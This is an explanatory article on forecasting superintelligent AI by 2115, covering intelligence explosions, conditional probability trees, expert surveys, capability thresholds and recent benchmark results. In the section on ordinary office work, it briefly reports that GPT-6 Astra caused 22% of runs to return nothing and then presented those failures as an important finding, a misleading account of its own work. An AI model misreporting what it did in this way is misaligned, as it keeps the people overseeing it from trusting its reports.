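# Forecasting superintelligent AI by 2115, with or without an intelligence explosion

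## Superintelligence, intelligence explosions and the question about 2115

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in virtually every field. Researchers and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether and when people will build it, and how suddenly it would surpass them. Public debate tends to merge the questions of timing and suddenness, but they are separate. Someone who expects AI to improve suddenly may expect superintelligence within years, but someone who thinks this will never happen can still expect superintelligence within a century, because that leaves a lot of time for ordinary progress.

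### Superintelligence, explosion and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The comparison is with the best individual humans. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess. General superhuman capability is a lower standard, which an AI meets if it does most tasks better than most humans. Such an AI could still fall short of the leading specialists in many fields. Other writers use different standards, and the choice changes a forecast considerably.

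In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Most of the disagreement about explosions is about how long each round of design would take.

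Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff that lasts months is fast, while one that lasts decades is slow. Bostrom divided takeoffs more finely into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A writer who rejects a "fast takeoff" may therefore be rejecting only one that lasts days or less.

AI can become superhuman without an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which AI reaches the level of the average person and then takes another fifty years to overtake the cleverest. During those years, people work with the machines as equals, repeatedly test their programming, and build institutions around them. By 2190 the machines may qualify as superintelligent, which everyone has long expected. If the same events happened a century earlier, superintelligence would exist by 2090,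 before the 2115 deadline and still without an explosion.

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, by the independent writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), makes the same distinction. AI could surpass humans gradually, one capability after another, while an "explosion" implies a trigger at a definite point, followed by very rapid growth. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but a slow ramp-up is more likely. An explosion could also fall short of superintelligence if it compressed several years of progress into a few months and then ran out of improvements before reaching Bostrom's threshold.

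### The calculator of August 2015

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford, put a calculator online for people considering work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm. According to the group's announcement, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the calculator was meant to estimate the chance that one more person joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final. Users had to guess the total risk from highly capable AI, how large the research community would be when risky systems arrived, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety effort would prevent. One user remarked that the tool had replaced confusion about one number with confusion about two others. The group admitted that the method was crude and expected the result to be correct to within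 a few factors of ten.

The guess about risk started an argument. Readers treated it as a question about how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and the drop-down menu offered answers from 90% down to 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Some people wanted to go lower. One objector put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less, a hundred times below the lowest option, and several others said much the same on social media. Whether any forecaster can justify that much confidence about a century of technology depends on how well such confident forecasts have done in the past.

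The wording of the question also matters. A user who commented under the announcement quoted the opening question as one about "the total existential risk associated with developing highly capable AI systems", which is different from whether superintelligence will exist. A person can think the technology very likely and catastrophe nearly impossible, and the computer scientist Michael Littman came close to that position in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. Littman gave roughly human-level AI a 90% chance by 2112 but, when asked about human extinction as a result of badly done AI, answered "epsilon", mathematicians' shorthand for a number close to zero. So "one in a million" may be a reasonable estimate for somebody to give of catastrophe but a wild one of whether the technology will exist. Anyone who quotes a figure from the 2015 argument has to check which of the two it refers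 to.

A hundred years from August 2015 is 2115. The date may not come only from the calculator, since a century is a natural round number for such a question. Littman's year for 90%, 2112, is only three years earlier. A century-long horizon covers slow routes to superintelligence as well as fast ones, whereas a ten-year question would exclude the slow ones. It also allows for some error about timing. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. A forecaster who is right about the direction of progress but wrong about its pace by a factor of two or three can still be right about 2115. The drawback is that hardly anyone who answers the question as an adult will live to see the result.

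### Probabilities by a date, on a condition and across branches

A cumulative probability is the chance that something has happened by a given date. Littman's full answer gave cumulative probabilities for human-level AI of 10% by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. A cumulative probability cannot fall as the date moves later, so Littman's figure for 2115 has to be at least 90%. Subtracting the figure for one date from the figure for a later date gives the chance of arrival between the two. Littman's answer puts 40 percentage points between 2050 and 2062, an average of more than three points a year, and another 40 between 2062 and 2112, an average of less than one point a year. The last ten points cover every year after 2112 and the possibility that human-level AI never arrives.

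A probability for a single date therefore leaves out much of what a forecaster believes about timing. Two forecasters can both give superintelligence a 90% chance by 2115 while one expects it in the 2030s and the other in the 2090s. They would disagree about many practical decisions in the meantime.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(A | B), which one reads as "the probability of A given B", and the definition is:

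P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The interviewer asked Littman for estimates on the assumption that no global catastrophe halts progress. An unconditional forecast based on them must also account for the chance of such a catastrophe.

A forecaster can use the same definition to update an old estimate. Littman originally gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 and a 90% chance by 2112. If it has not arrived by 2062, 50 points of the original probability remain, and 40 of those lie before 2112, so the chance of human-level AI by 2112 falls from 90% to 40/50, or 80%. A forecaster in 2026 who starts from a number written in 2015 has to lower it in the same way for the years that have passed without superintelligence. The forecaster must also account for what did happen in those years, which for AI raises the estimate by much more than the first correction lowers it.

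Rearranging the definition gives a rule for multiplying probabilities: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Forecasters use it to estimate the probability of a long chain of events. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke an existential catastrophe from AI into a series of enabling steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied them together. The result, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, was roughly 5% by 2070, and a year later Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. This method works only if the probability for each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and it is easy to forget this and estimate each step on its own. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, which makes the final outcome look unlikely, but the true figure could be several times higher if success at the early steps would make the later ones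 close to certain.

A chain also covers only one route. When several routes lead to the same outcome, the forecaster draws a tree, multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds up the branches. The branches must not overlap, and between them they must cover every case. Let S stand for "superintelligence exists by 2115" and E for "an intelligence explosion happens before then". The rule is:

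P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E)

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 40%. If one happens, the probability of superintelligence by 2115 is 95%, with the other 5% covering explosions that end before reaching superintelligence. If none happens, ordinary progress has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence by then. The first case contributes 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and the second contributes 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, for a total of 68%.

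If a sceptic halves the probability of an explosion to 20%, the total becomes 0.19 + 0.40, or 59%. If the sceptic rules out an explosion altogether, the total is still 50%. An argument against an explosion shifts probability to the scenario without one, where superintelligence is less likely but still quite possible. How much the total falls depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities, which may be modest over a century. Over ten years the gap would be much wider, because slow progress would have little time to produce superintelligence.

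People also easily confuse the probability of superintelligence given an explosion with the probability of an explosion given superintelligence. In the first version of the example, superintelligence is 95% likely if there is an explosion. If superintelligence exists in 2115, the probability that there was an explosion is 0.38/0.68, or about 56%. Someone who swaps the two figures will conclude that superintelligence could hardly have come about without an explosion.

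### The question in December 2026

Superintelligent AI was still a small area of study in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that the charity evaluator took up the subject because the stakes looked high and philanthropists seemed to be paying it little attention. GiveWell first tried to work out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about these risks. Most people in the field considered human-level AI a matter for later generations of researchers.

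Forecasters in December 2026 can study systems that do some of the work of improving AI, which forecasters in 2015 had to imagine. In March 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reported that the best models beat human experts at AI research tasks over two hours but lost to them over eight, and that OpenAI's model o3 had raised the top score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, from 2% to 25%. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, the activity Good's argument depends on. These abilities remain uneven, and no public model greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains.

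The question about 2115 is therefore now partly a question about the next few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, sees a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade of its publication, and Hastings-Woodhouse found that insiders at AI companies commonly expected superintelligence in two or three years. If these forecasts are right, the question will be settled very early in the period; otherwise, slower routes to superintelligence still have most of the nearly ninety years that remain at the time of writing. Measurements of present systems help with forecasting the next few years, but they are much less informative about the 2080s, for which forecasters have to rely on general arguments about how long technical progress can continue. The objectors of 2015 complained about the lowest probability on the menu, but a reader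 who follows AI today might well be more irritated that the highest was 90%.

To make a forecast for 2115, a forecaster first chooses a threshold for superhuman AI and estimates the chance that AI crosses it in time, with or without an intelligence explosion. The forecaster then studies the explosion itself by modeling how hard each further improvement becomes, measuring the returns to AI research to feed into that model, and checking for obstacles, such as a shortage of computing hardware, that could hold back a takeoff. Next, the forecaster compares the model with what AI laboratories report about their own research, and other people's forecasts with their track records. It makes sense to combine the estimates in a tree, and to consider what decisions the results can support, only after these steps.

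## Choosing the threshold

A forecast of superintelligent AI by 2115 can be tested only if people then could agree on whether it had come true. "Superintelligent AI exists" is too vague, because two judges could examine the same machine and disagree about which abilities count, whether to compare it with ordinary people or leading experts, and whether it still qualifies if it costs more to run than the people it outperforms. Survey designers and forecasters have written more precise definitions, and the choice of definition can change the estimated arrival date by decades.

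### A ladder of thresholds

These five versions run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. AI does most tasks better than most humans. This is general superhuman capability. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, describes a related scale by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google, on which a "competent" general AI is as good as half of skilled adults. The word "skilled" makes that standard harder to meet, since most adults have no particular skill at most specialized work.
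2. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, which means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording comes from a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It leaves out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury.
3. Every occupation is fully automatable. The same survey calls this full automation of labor. It arrives once people could build machines that do the work of any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone builds them.
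4. There is "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", a phrase from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own web page. The question allows "vastly better" to mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI that merely matched human professionals at a thousandth of the price would count.
5. AI is more capable than large organizations of people. A judge would need something more definite, for instance that AI can complete any project at least as well and as quickly as the best organization of 10,000 people.

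The order is only rough, because the definitions differ both in how much better AI has to be and in how many human activities it has to cover. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a very large lead in "virtually all" domains, while HLMI requires a small lead in every task. An AI that far surpassed every scientist, lawyer and engineer but could not wire a house would meet Bostrom's definition without qualifying as HLMI.

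A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one model at once, but nobody can copy an engineer. A forecaster who compares AI with a single expert should say whether "AI" means one copy of the model or as many as its owner can afford to run.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The best evidence that wording matters comes from the survey that supplied three of these definitions. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. The team invited 20,066 researchers, offered $50 for taking part, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about the subject. About 15% of those with working addresses replied. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between respondents and non-respondents and found none likely to change the results much.

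Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions. The HLMI question drew 1,714 usable answers and the one on full automation of labor drew 774. Both were about when the technology would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

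The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor. A forecaster who relied on this survey's HLMI wording would conclude that machines will probably be able to outdo people at everything long before the 2115 deadline, while one who relied on the full-automation wording would put the chance by 2115 at just under 50%.

That pattern is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. By any given date, full automation of labor ought to be at least as likely as HLMI, but the researchers surveyed in 2023, as a group, put it 69 years later. Earlier surveys show the same pattern. The 2016 survey gave 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for full automation, and the 2022 survey gave 2060 and 2164.

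Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the full automation question did not. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, since respondents would have to consider a severe and lasting disruption quite probable. People may also have read "full automation" as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question's wording excluded this.

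The survey provides some evidence against another suggestion, that "occupation" brings physical work to mind more than "task" does. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often gave answers in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). If they had been thinking mainly of physical work, one would expect more of them to have named physical jobs, such as electrician.

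Those answers fit better with the remaining suggested explanation, the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and then think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. People who have just pictured one hard-to-automate job may well give later dates than people thinking about "every task" in the abstract. This remains a guess, because the survey did not test it separately.

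How the survey asked for dates also had a large effect. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The survey gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The well-known 2047 date therefore combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057, both from members of the same profession who were asked about the same event in the same month. For comparison, the combined HLMI date moved by 13 years during a year of rapid progress that included the release of GPT-4.

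### Whether AI has already reached the lowest rung

A threshold is useless for forecasting if AI has already passed it, and there is a serious case that AI has already reached general superhuman capability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have arrived. AGI is a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) took it to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He tried a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and judged that it "almost" met that definition.

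*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic test, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

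In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than a year later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the rise to 15.8% came from better equipment. The testers had started giving each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it judged the work acceptable or the budget ran out. Even allowing for that, the increase over thirteen months is very large.

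Progress in mathematics has been even further ahead of expectations. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, but only 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. House wiring has had no comparable result, so the researchers were wrong about the order as well as the timing.

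The evidence on the other side comes mostly from ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results like an employee's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee.

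Mollick found something similar with taste. Fable 5.2 rebuilt the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course, and the first version was accurate but joyless. The next felt like a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but had not identified any of them itself. The Center for AI Safety lists some stranger gaps, such as transcribing music and testing a video game by playing it, which skilled people do quickly and current models cannot.

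Whether AI is better than people at "most tasks" depends heavily on whether physical work counts. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labor and anything that requires dealing with people, and Mollick's definition does the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of all working hours involve handling objects or dealing with people face to face, and that AI is worse than people at all of it. Suppose also that AI is better than most people at 90% of the rest, which is computer work. It would then be ahead in only 36% of all work, so it would pass a "most tasks" test only if physical and face-to-face work were excluded.

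"Most humans" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean most specialists or most adults. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform Upwork, so a rate of 41.3% means that AI matched an experienced specialist in about two projects out of five. One project required a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone and photorealistic pictures of it. Most adults could not do that at all. The rate would surely be far above 50% if AI were compared with the average adult, even though it still falls short of the specialist on most projects.

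Whether AI can do "most tasks" depends on who picks the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Within two months, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark in *GDPx* covering eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and biology. The best model scored 12%. Test designers look for tasks that AI cannot yet do, because a test that every model passes is uninformative. Epoch, for example, removed a simple chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right. Low scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence about the share of all tasks that AI can do.

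The definition of general superhuman capability does not mention cost, but HLMI and full automation of labor both require machines to be cheaper as well as better than human workers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Results from the Remote Labor Index allow a rough comparison with the price of human work. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, against an average of $633 for the human work. With the same spending and a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would fall to about $363. A client would also have to pay someone to tell the good results from the bad. When the AI fails, the index's own measure of savings counts only the human price and leaves out the cost of the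 failed attempt.

AI in December 2026 has very probably passed the lowest threshold if it is compared with the average adult on intellectual work done on a computer. It has not passed that threshold if physical and face-to-face work counts in proportion to the time people spend on it, and it is far from HLMI, which allows no weak areas. A forecaster who wants an open question about 2115 should choose a higher threshold, or at least require physical work.

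### Level and speed

A threshold sets a level of ability but not how fast AI must reach it. The table uses Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence and gives one hypothetical scenario for each combination of level and speed.

| | An intelligence explosion happens before 2115 | No intelligence explosion happens before 2115 |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence exists by 2115** | In 2034 a laboratory hands its research over to AI. The AI makes ten years' worth of progress in eight months, and by 2036 it is far ahead of the best people in virtually every field. | AI overtakes people in one field after another: law in the 2040s, surgery in the 2060s, building work in the 2080s. By 2095 it is far ahead in virtually all of them, and no single year stands out. |
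| **Superintelligence does not exist by 2115** | In 2034 AI makes five years' worth of progress in six months, mostly in software and mathematics. Then the easy improvements run out. In 2115 the best people still lead in many fields. | Better chips become too expensive in the 2030s, and governments restrict the largest training runs. In 2115 AI is a brilliant but uneven assistant that needs checking. |

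Asking only whether superintelligence exists by 2115 gives the same answer for both stories in the top row, although people would have had sixty more years to prepare in one of them. Asking only about an explosion does not distinguish the two stories in the left column. A lower threshold would move some stories up a row without changing their columns. In the lower-left story, for example, AI might well do most tasks better than most humans.

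The columns also need exact wording. The 2023 survey included a question about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years, but that covers technology in general. For AI itself, a forecaster could ask whether models gain as much in some six-month period as they did in the previous three years, on tests chosen beforehand. No scale of AI ability is generally accepted, so people could dispute the choice of tests. The question should also require that AI's own research caused most of the speed-up. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index was very fast, but larger budgets, more staff and more computing hardware could produce the same rise, so the jump does not by itself show an explosion.

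### A checklist for a judgeable question

One judgeable question about superintelligence would be: "By the end of 2115, has anyone publicly demonstrated AI that beats the leading human specialists in at least nine out of ten blind comparisons, in at least 95% of the occupations on a list fixed in 2026, at no more than the specialists' own price, according to panels drawn from those occupations?" The figures are arbitrary and another forecaster could reasonably change them. Any such question has to settle six things:

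- The task set. The question should fix a list of tasks or occupations in advance, so that nobody can later drop the ones AI has mastered. It should say whether physical and face-to-face work is on the list, and whether "most" means most tasks, most working hours or most pay.
- The comparison group. This could be the average adult, a typical professional, the best individual or a whole organization. The question should also say how many copies of the AI may work together.
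- The cost. A limit should cover failed attempts and the human time spent on checking, since an AI can be cheap per attempt and expensive per success.
- Feasibility or deployment. The 2023 survey counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, should it choose to. That is difficult to judge when no laboratory has tried. A public demonstration is easier to verify, though it would miss a system that its owner keeps secret. Widespread use is easier still, but it also depends on laws and on what customers want.
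- The judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that agreed with human evaluators on older models and then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, when the human figure was 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that the model had made with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this meant opening the file and inspecting it. Over a century the question also needs a rule for replacing judges who retire or institutions that close.
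- The date. The question should give a last day and say whether one success before then is enough. It should also say what happens if a war or some other catastrophe stops research.

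## Estimating the chance of superhuman AI by 2115

After choosing a threshold for superhuman AI, a forecaster can start with the opinions of people who follow AI closely. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is hard to use for 2115 because the 50% date was 2047 with one wording of the question and 2116 with the other. A newer panel has answered a more definite question about the end of this century, which does not specify whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

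### An expert panel's 80%

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters about AI. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

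AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. For office work, this standard is higher than general superhuman capability because the AI has to beat people near the top of each profession. The standard requires no physical work, so an AI could meet it and still be far from HLMI. A footnote to the same article uses "top human performance" as the standard, which would be harder to reach.

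Relying on panelists' agreement gives the question a clear way to resolve, but their agreeing that AGI exists is slightly different from its existing. AGI could exist while most panelists deny it, perhaps because they have raised their standards or because a laboratory keeps its best system secret. They could also agree that AGI exists before it does. Nobody knows whether the panel will still exist in the 2090s, or who would be on it.

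Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 date in the article's heading.

The panel's question stops at 2100, fifteen years short of the deadline. On these figures, 40% of the probability is left in 2065 and 20% is left in 2100, so half of it arrives in 35 years. If the rest arrives at the same rate, the share left in 2115 is:

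20% × (1/2)^(15/35) ≈ 15%

That puts the chance of AGI by 2115 at about 85%. If the last 20% instead represents the chance that AGI never arrives, the answer stays at 80%. If half of it represents "never" and the other half keeps shrinking at its own rate, the answer is about 84%. Under these assumptions, the extra fifteen years add at most about five percentage points.

The approximation multiplies medians from two separate questions, so the result may not match what a typical expert would say about 2065 if asked directly. It also leaves out a lot of disagreement among the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The steady rate after 2065 is a guess. The panel's figures imply that the remaining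 probability shrinks by about 2.7% a year between 2050 and 2065 but only 2% a year after that, so it may well shrink even more slowly after 2100.

The forecasts also date from the spring of 2026, and the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis. An early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but it is consistent with Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated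 it*, which finds that most forecasters have recently expected progress to be slower than it was. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to shrink the last 20%, because AI's progress in mathematics should do little to change the mind of someone who expects a war or a permanent ban.

### Multiplying necessary steps

Instead of asking a panel, a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of necessary steps, as Carlsmith did for an existential catastrophe. The physicist Michael Nielsen applied the method to a period of a hundred years, which ends in 2111. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used three events. A is the creation of computers with at least human intelligence. B is those computers rapidly and repeatedly improving themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. C is a transformation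 that leaves the world unrecognizable, which the writer Vernor Vinge had called the Singularity. C cannot happen without B, nor B without A, so:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | B)

Nielsen put the range that a reasonable person could defend at 0.1 to 0.9 for A, the same for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.2% to just over 70% that all three hold. Narrower ranges for a person of moderate views gave roughly 1% to 50%.

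Only A, the development of human-level AI, matters for whether superhuman AI will exist, and Nielsen's range for A alone is 10% to 90%. The 0.2% figure also requires an intelligence explosion (B) and a transformed world, so it is too low to use as the low estimate for superhuman AI. A forecaster does have to reduce the estimate for A somewhat if the chosen threshold is above human level, but this reduction is much smaller than the increase from dropping the other two requirements.

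Nielsen defends these limits on the grounds that people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. An estimate of 1% for A would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it compares with computing, which Nielsen did not believe anyone had. An estimate of 99% would require similar confidence that there are no unknown obstacles. The argument still works against extreme answers, but the lower limit of 10% looks out of date. It was much easier to defend in 2011, when no AI could do a freelancer's job or prove a famous conjecture.

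Small disagreements about each step also grow when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities. None of Nielsen's ranges spans more than a factor of nine, yet the highest product is about 360 times the lowest. The problem gets worse with more steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of software, hardware and political steps to get 0.4%. One critic objected that two of the steps, AGI that costs less than $25 an hour to run and a massive expansion of chip and power production, are strongly correlated. The authors agreed, but replied that their 46% for chip production already assumed success at the earlier steps and would otherwise have been far lower.

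That is a fair answer about correlation, but the chain still covers only one route. The early deadline matters even more, because requirements such as building enough chip factories are much harder to meet by 2043 than by 2115. The product of the probabilities can therefore be very low for 2043 even if superhuman AI is likely by 2115.

### Priors from the record of other research goals

Step-multiplication requires an opinion about what AI still lacks. Tom Davidson, then working on AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid relying on one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knows only how much effort has gone into the field since then and that it has not produced AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His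 aim is to find a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster then adjusts for more detailed evidence.

The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Let f be the probability of success in the very first year, n the number of years that have failed so far and m the number of years ahead. With the settings that Davidson prefers, the chance of success within those m years works out as:

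P = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

The estimate depends heavily on f, the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of trying. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in effect sets f at 1/2. After 64 years without success, that gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejects this value because it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to give AGI an even chance within a year.

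Other research goals suggest a better value. Davidson lists eleven ambitious technologies and scientific advances that serious fields set out to achieve, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so Davidson lowers the estimate based on it. Famous mathematical conjectures offer better data but a weaker analogy. Before AI began to solve them, an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and how many such technologies people are trying to build at once. Based on the four comparisons, Davidson prefers a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

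For the 95 years from 2020 to 2115, the formula gives 21% with f = 1/300, and 8% and 37% at the ends of the range. Some versions of Davidson's full model count growth in the number of researchers or in computing power as trials, which raises the estimate because both have grown quickly. The model also starts with a 10% to 20% weight on AGI being impossible. Its central estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a low estimate of 5% and a high one of 35%.

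Davidson describes all the arguments for the value of f as fairly weak and says that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more. The larger problem for a forecaster in 2026 is that the method counts failures to develop AGI but leaves out progress toward it. In the simple version, six more years without AGI therefore lower the estimate for 2115 from 21% to 19%.

The method is more useful against extreme pessimism. Even if someone knew only that a serious field had tried and failed for decades to build AGI, Davidson's range would give them at least an 8% chance of AGI by 2115. That is 80,000 times the one-in-a-million chance that an objector proposed in 2015.

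### Forecasts that use the detailed evidence

People who base their forecasts on the abilities of current systems usually expect AGI much earlier than the LEAP experts do. In the autumn of 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2028 and October 2036. The median for a weaker version of the question was September 2027.

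About 1,900 forecasters have answered the main question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and their median has shifted by years. It was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 a year later. Swings of three years matter to anyone planning for the 2030s but have almost no effect on a forecast for 2115, for which the far end of the distribution is more relevant. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters put only a 1.7% probability on dates after 2199, including never, whereas the LEAP experts put 20% on everything after 2100.

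Part of that difference comes from the definition. The criteria, as listed in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, include a two-hour conversation by text, images and audio in which human judges try to unmask a single AI system. Fooling judges for two hours is probably easier than beating top professionals in every office job. Anyone can join Metaculus, so people who already expect a lot from AI may be more inclined to answer. Forecasters will not be alive when their answers are scored in 2199, so they have little incentive to think hard about the last few percentage points.

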